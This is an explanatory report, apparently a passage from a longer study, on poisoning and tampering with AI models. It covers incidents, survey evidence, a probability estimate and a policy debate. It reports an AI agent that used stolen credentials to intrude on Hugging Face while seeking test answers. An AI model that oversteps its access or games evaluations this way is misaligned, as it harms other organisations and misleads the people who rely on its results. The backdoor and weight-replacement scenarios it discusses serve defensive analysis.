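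This is easier to believe because the agent was apparently looking for test answers, and changing somebody's model would not have helped it find them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the account, also said that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That suggests the agent didn't delete data, but it doesn't rule out edits to a model file, which would go through different commands.

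### What an intruder in that position could have changed

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. Hugging Face found that nobody had altered the public models, but this doesn't establish whether the agent could have. That would depend on whether any of the stolen credentials allowed it to write to the storage as well as read from it.

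An intruder with write access could have replaced the weights of a popular model. PoisonGPT relied on users overlooking a misspelled name, but the altered model would have appeared on its real developer's page. The change could also have been tiny, since Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. A model with a million downloads a month would have been downloaded about 150,000 times during the four-and-a-half-day intrusion.

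Public datasets would have been another target. Anyone who downloaded an altered dataset and trained on it could have produced a poisoned model, and that model would have stayed poisoned even after Hugging Face restored the original data. An intruder could also have used the company's software packages to run malicious code on developers' computers. That would have been an ordinary software attack at first, but the code could then have changed the weights of models stored there.

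People could probably have detected a replaced model if they had checked. Many users and companies would have had copies from before 9 July and could have compared the hashes. New users would have had no earlier copy to compare, and if the intruder could change both the file and the hash shown beside it, the two would still have matched. The developer's signature, if there was one, would still have exposed the switch.

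In December 2023, the company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face access tokens that people had left exposed online. Some gave permission to change the repositories of well-known open-weight models, including Meta's Llama. A criminal with one of these tokens could have published an altered model under a trusted name without breaking into Hugging Face itself. Lasso reported the problem to the owners and did not tamper with the models. Its findings do not show that a criminal found one of the tokens first.

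It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face case meets the second condition. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in, but Hugging Face hadn't authorised it, and the agent acted against Hugging Face's interests. If the agent had altered a public model to get a better test score, it would be odd to treat that as a harmless accident just because no person wanted it. Hugging Face found no altered model, so this doesn't affect the result here, but it may matter in future incidents.

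### The four conditions applied

| Incident | Did learned behaviour change? | Was it hostile? | Was it a generative model in real use? | Has anyone confirmed a change in learned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No, only an attack |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–2018 | Unknown | Yes | No, a classifier | No, only attempts |
| PyTorch-nightly, 2022 | No sign of it | Disputed | No, a software library | No |
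| Model files reported by JFrog, 2024 | Not shown | Unclear, some may have been research | Not shown | No |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Unclear | Yes, according to ByteDance | No, a research project | No, only interference with training |
| "Basilisk Venom", 2025 | Possibly | Debatable | Yes | No |
| Grok's instructions, February and May 2025 | No, according to xAI's explanation | Unauthorised, motive unclear | Yes | No |
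| Amazon Q, 2025 | No | Yes, though the intruder called it a warning | Yes | No |
| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | No |
| DuckDuckGo's search summary, 2026 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No sign of it | Unauthorised, but no person intended it | No altered model found | No |

The ByteDance and DeepSeek cases come closest. ByteDance acknowledged a deliberate attack on training but said it did not affect a product. DeepSeek's model was in public use, but nobody has shown that the planted text changed it. Tay might also qualify if Microsoft released enough information about how the chatbot learned.

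On 4 December, Anand (2026) warned businesses in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files were enough to mislead a language model. This figure is consistent with the gibberish experiment, but the researchers ran that experiment on their own models.

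## Why no major compromise had been confirmed by early 2024

In February 2024, ChatGPT had been public for about 15 months, and researchers had been publishing poisoning attacks on text-generating models since at least 2020. Yet no company had announced that an attacker had corrupted one of its well-known models, and no outsider had proved that this had happened. Attackers may not have tried, or their attempts may have failed. They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or developers may have noticed and kept quiet.

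### Cases on record in February 2024

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) is a useful record of what the public knew at the time. The UK government commissioned it from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, which set a cut-off date of 10 February 2024 for their sources. They collected cyberattacks linked to weaknesses in AI, including both real attacks and proofs of concept. Their summary mentions 23 cases, but their table describes 22, which break down as follows:

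| Who carried it out | Generative systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, security testers and other demonstrators | 6 | 11 |
| Criminals, other hostile users or unknown parties | 1 | 4 |

The generative systems include translation services, since they also write text. The only hostile case among them is Tay in 2016, which the study describes as poisoning, though it is unknown whether users changed Tay's weights. By this count, there was at most one known hostile poisoning of a generative model. Researchers made the only other altered generative model on the list, PoisonGPT.

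One of the other hostile cases may have been an attempt at poisoning. In 2020, somebody flooded a malware-sharing service with altered copies of one family of ransomware, some of which didn't run. The target could have been security systems that learn from such samples, but the study gives no evidence that any model changed.

The paper names the scarcity of real cases as a limitation and attributes it to how recently industry had begun to combine AI and cybersecurity. It also uses only English-language sources. Its list of cases therefore shows how little had been published but can't show how often attacks happened.

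### What practitioners had seen

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Poisoning came first, with ten votes. The researchers suggest that Tay's fame may explain this, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. Surveys can uncover incidents that never reached the news, but this question was about what people feared, so the answers don't show that any of the organisations had suffered a poisoning attack.

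*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about their experience, and 17.3% said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems or workflows. When the researchers asked for details, many of the answers were vague or described ordinary security problems, such as hackers using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only two described poisoning, and one of those gave almost no detail. The other said that employees of a partner company, who were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work and harmed the models.

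The labelling case is a credible report of deliberate poisoning, but it is anonymous, and the respondent doesn't say what kind of models were involved. The survey came out before ChatGPT, when few companies were using large language models. Its 1.4% rate for poisoning isn't a reliable estimate for the industry, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities.

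### Cheaper attacks paid better

Attackers may have had little reason to poison a model when easier methods worked. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers choose whatever method takes the least effort to reach their goal. Academic attacks often rely on gradients, which are calculations that show how to change an input so that it misleads a model. The researchers found no incident in the AI Incident Database that used them.

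They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had been using for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods can confuse a commercial detector, but it doesn't rule out that attackers also use sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that had made the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients well, the detector might have confidently accepted the page, which would then not have been in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

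The study also deals mostly with fooling models that have already been trained. An attacker trying to poison a language model through the web doesn't need gradients and can just publish text. That costs very little, so money was probably not the main obstacle. The long and uncertain wait for a new model was a bigger one.

The time people spend on an attack also matters. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal might prefer the faster method even though it took more attempts. Researchers rarely account for this effort. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

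The UK list also includes attackers who made money without changing a model. One man wore wigs to get stolen identities past an automated identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in Californian unemployment benefits. Two people in China fed false camera images to a tax office's face recognition system as part of a $77 million fraud. Both crimes produced money directly, which poisoning a chatbot would not necessarily have done.

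*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) also concludes that conventional cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the system. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

Attackers sometimes try poisoning when it is easy and profitable, as spammers did with Gmail's filter, but few people could expect a similar profit from poisoning a chatbot in 2023. This is the best-supported explanation for why no major compromise by criminals had been confirmed. It is less convincing for governments, which can wait and may want influence or access more than money.

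### Attempts may have failed

Some people may have tried to poison a model and failed. Filters might have removed their text, or clean data and later training might have kept the model from learning the intended behaviour. Experiments make this plausible, since filters rejected most of the pages where Graf and colleagues had planted comments, and post-training has removed some backdoors.

An attacker in 2022 or 2023 also had to guess how much text to plant, because Souly and colleagues did not publish their results until October 2025. The attacker had no practical way to test the guess on a commercial model.

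Attackers also had little time. Someone who began poisoning web pages in early 2023, after ChatGPT's success, would have had to wait for a developer to collect the pages, train a new model on them and release it. Even a well-designed attack might not have reached the public by February 2024.

Failed attempts would be very hard to count, because a model that never learned the poison would behave normally. Researchers could look for the planted text in public datasets, but they would need to know what to search for. Carlini and colleagues searched for maliciously reused domains and found none, which is weak evidence against one kind of attempt.

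Many practitioners also thought that outsiders couldn't access their data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents gave this reason for considering poisoning irrelevant 14 times, more often than any other. One said that all the training data came from the organisation's own clinical studies. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 study of 271 AI practitioners, noted that nobody knew what fraction of companies allowed access to their training data. Even if most companies did keep outsiders out, we could infer little from that about developers of large language models, because they train on text from the open web.

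### Attacks may have gone unnoticed

Few organisations were prepared to detect an attack on a model. In a study of 28 organisations by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried more about phishing emails and malware and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

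Not much seems to have changed by early 2024. None of the five organisations interviewed for the UK study had a plan for responding to cyberattacks on AI systems. But only one had deployed AI of its own, so the others may not have needed such a plan yet. Developers of large models presumably had more expertise, but they too lacked good detectors. IARPA's TrojAI programme didn't test detectors on large language models until April 2024.

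An organisation might also notice a problem without realising that an attacker had caused it. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described a new model that performed worse than its predecessor because a single family of malware was overrepresented in the training data. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter and said the incident only resembled a poisoning attack. Someone could also mistake a real attack for a configuration error.

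*First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a security newsletter from early 2026, argued that most companies weren't looking for attacks on their AI. Its author's team had, within hours, compromised every AI system it examined. This suggests that attackers could get in, but breaking into an AI system is different from altering the model inside it. The attack in the newsletter's title didn't involve poisoning either. Somebody had sent more than 80,000 requests over eleven days to find badly secured servers that would give them free access to commercial models.

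Poor detection makes a hidden, narrowly targeted compromise much more plausible than a hidden large-scale criminal campaign. A criminal who used a backdoor to steal money from many people would leave victims and financial records, and somebody would probably investigate. A spy agency, however, might plant a backdoor in 2023 and save it for a crisis. Nobody would see the effects until the agency used it, and even then the result might look like an ordinary software flaw.

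### Developers may have kept quiet

A company that found a poisoned model could retrain or withdraw it without explaining why. The poisoning cases in Grosse and colleagues' survey came from anonymous replies, and the researchers describe their survey as the first to estimate how often incidents occur without media coverage. The newsletter's author also writes that people share stories of attacks in private forums. These sources suggest that companies keep some incidents private, but they don't suggest that any company hid the compromise of a major generative model.

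Outsiders who discovered a problem often had nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Six explicitly accepted reports of data poisoning, and one excluded them. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

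Fewer of these policies addressed AI in early 2024. Piao and colleagues traced earlier versions of the policies and found the first mention of AI in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its reward programme. Only about a dozen companies seem to have made AI-related changes by the end of 2023, compared with at least 20 in 2024.

Some of the rules would also make a backdoor hard to report. Five companies said they might reject reports of certain AI flaws because the flaws couldn't be reproduced. Someone who had seen a model misbehave once but didn't know the trigger might be unable to reproduce the behavior. Fear of legal action could also discourage people from reporting, because only 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI promised to protect researchers who followed the rules, compared with 67% of the policies that mentioned it.

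These policies cover reports from outsiders, so they don't show whether a company would announce a compromise that its own staff had found. The law in early 2024 did little to require an announcement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation required companies to tell regulators about certain breaches of personal data. From December 2023, US rules required most publicly traded companies to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. An intruder who altered such a company's model might have triggered the US rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded at the time. Neither rule clearly applied to a company that had unknowingly trained on a poisoned web page.

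Newer laws come closer to covering poisoning. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law counts unauthorised changes to a model's weights as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury, so a developer who removed a backdoor before it hurt anyone might have nothing to report. Required reports go to officials and may never become public.

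A compromise is hard to keep secret. The sabotage at ByteDance became public through social media before the company confirmed it. Companies also can't control what outsiders publish about open-weight models, and a researcher who found a real backdoor in a popular one would have good reason to announce it. A cover-up is therefore most plausible when the model is closed and only a few employees know about the problem.

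### What the silence is worth

How much the lack of confirmed cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real compromise was to become public. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that at least one major compromise had happened by early 2024. Let c be the probability that somebody would have publicly confirmed it by then. The probability of a compromise given the silence is:

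P(compromise | silence) = p(1 − c) ÷ [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p) ]

The following figures are invented. Suppose p is 10%. If a real compromise had an 80% chance of becoming public, the silence would lower the estimate to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

If the chance of confirmation was only 5%, the estimate would hardly change:

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

The chance that an attack would be publicly confirmed could plausibly be as low as 5%. Suppose there was a 40% chance that anyone would notice the strange behaviour, a 50% chance that they would then trace it to an attack, and a 25% chance that they would then prove it publicly. Multiplying these gives 5%. An attack that millions of users could see would be much more likely to be confirmed than a backdoor aimed at one company.

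The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that attackers weren't routinely corrupting major models than that nobody had ever done it. If there had been 20 compromises, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of at least one confirmation would have been about 64%.

A longer period without a confirmed compromise does not necessarily make it less likely that one has occurred. By December 2026, investigators had had almost three more years and better tools, which might raise the chance that a compromise would have been confirmed (c) to 30%. But attackers had also had more time, more models to attack and more to gain, which might raise the prior probability of a compromise (p) to 15%. With those figures, the probability of a compromise, given that none had been confirmed, would be about 11%, slightly higher than in early 2024.

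### Disagreement over how much poisoning matters

Two years after the UK study's cut-off date, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that the practical feasibility of tampering "has not been established". Tampering here means interfering with an AI system's development to change how it later behaves, for example by adding a backdoor or a hidden objective. According to the report, some researchers expect more capable models to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour that is hard to detect, while others think security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

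Three months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, had warned that poisoning a model might take far fewer resources than defending one. The two statements are compatible. Writing 250 documents takes little effort, but nobody has shown that an outsider can get them into a leading company's training data and have the backdoor survive in the finished product.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make a strong case in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't worry much about poisoning. They calculate risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and they put the probability of poisoning close to zero for an average company. An attacker who knows enough to poison a company's model usually has an easier way to hurt the company. Companies can also reduce the risk cheaply, for example by signing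 each training example and its label to make later changes obvious, or by returning to an older copy of the data.

The researchers also searched for real cases of poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of a company's model, and found none. But they excluded attacks carried out entirely by human effort, including the one on Tay, so their search was likely to miss some of the simplest attacks. They acknowledge that their probabilities rest partly on their own judgement. At least three of their eight cases are also in the UK list, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that real attacks are rare.

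Like a hash, a signature can't show that the data was harmless when the company collected it. Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker could still poison the source but argue that this is harder. Their argument seems right for a company with its own customer records, but less so for a developer that trains on billions of web pages.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that poisoning should be taken more seriously, partly because the motive to attack grows as governments come to depend on AI. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In their main scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent that writes software for banks, defence contractors and government agencies, which would take far less work than breaking into each organisation separately. Small amounts of poison also become harder to find as training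 datasets grow.

Banerjee and Aarne also say that such attacks are already happening, but their example is the disputed claim that planted jailbreak text on GitHub affected DeepSeek's R1. Their argument about motives doesn't depend on this example. If that argument is right, attackers will become more interested in poisoning over time, so a lack of cases in early 2024 is only weak evidence against it. This also makes the prediction hard to disprove, because someone can always say that the attacks haven't started yet or haven't been noticed.

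Much of this disagreement comes from considering different targets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual chance of a successful attack is one in 10,000. A company that would lose $1 million has an expected loss of $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of a defence. If an attack on a coding model used across an economy might do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Raff and colleagues could therefore be right about the average company even if Banerjee and Aarne are right about the few developers whose models everyone else uses.

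The two sides also differ on whether past attacks are a good guide. Raff and colleagues reason from known attackers, most of whom wanted quick results. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with governments, which have spent years on secret operations against other kinds of software. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may commit to defences that don't work, but if they wait for a confirmed case, the damage may already be serious.
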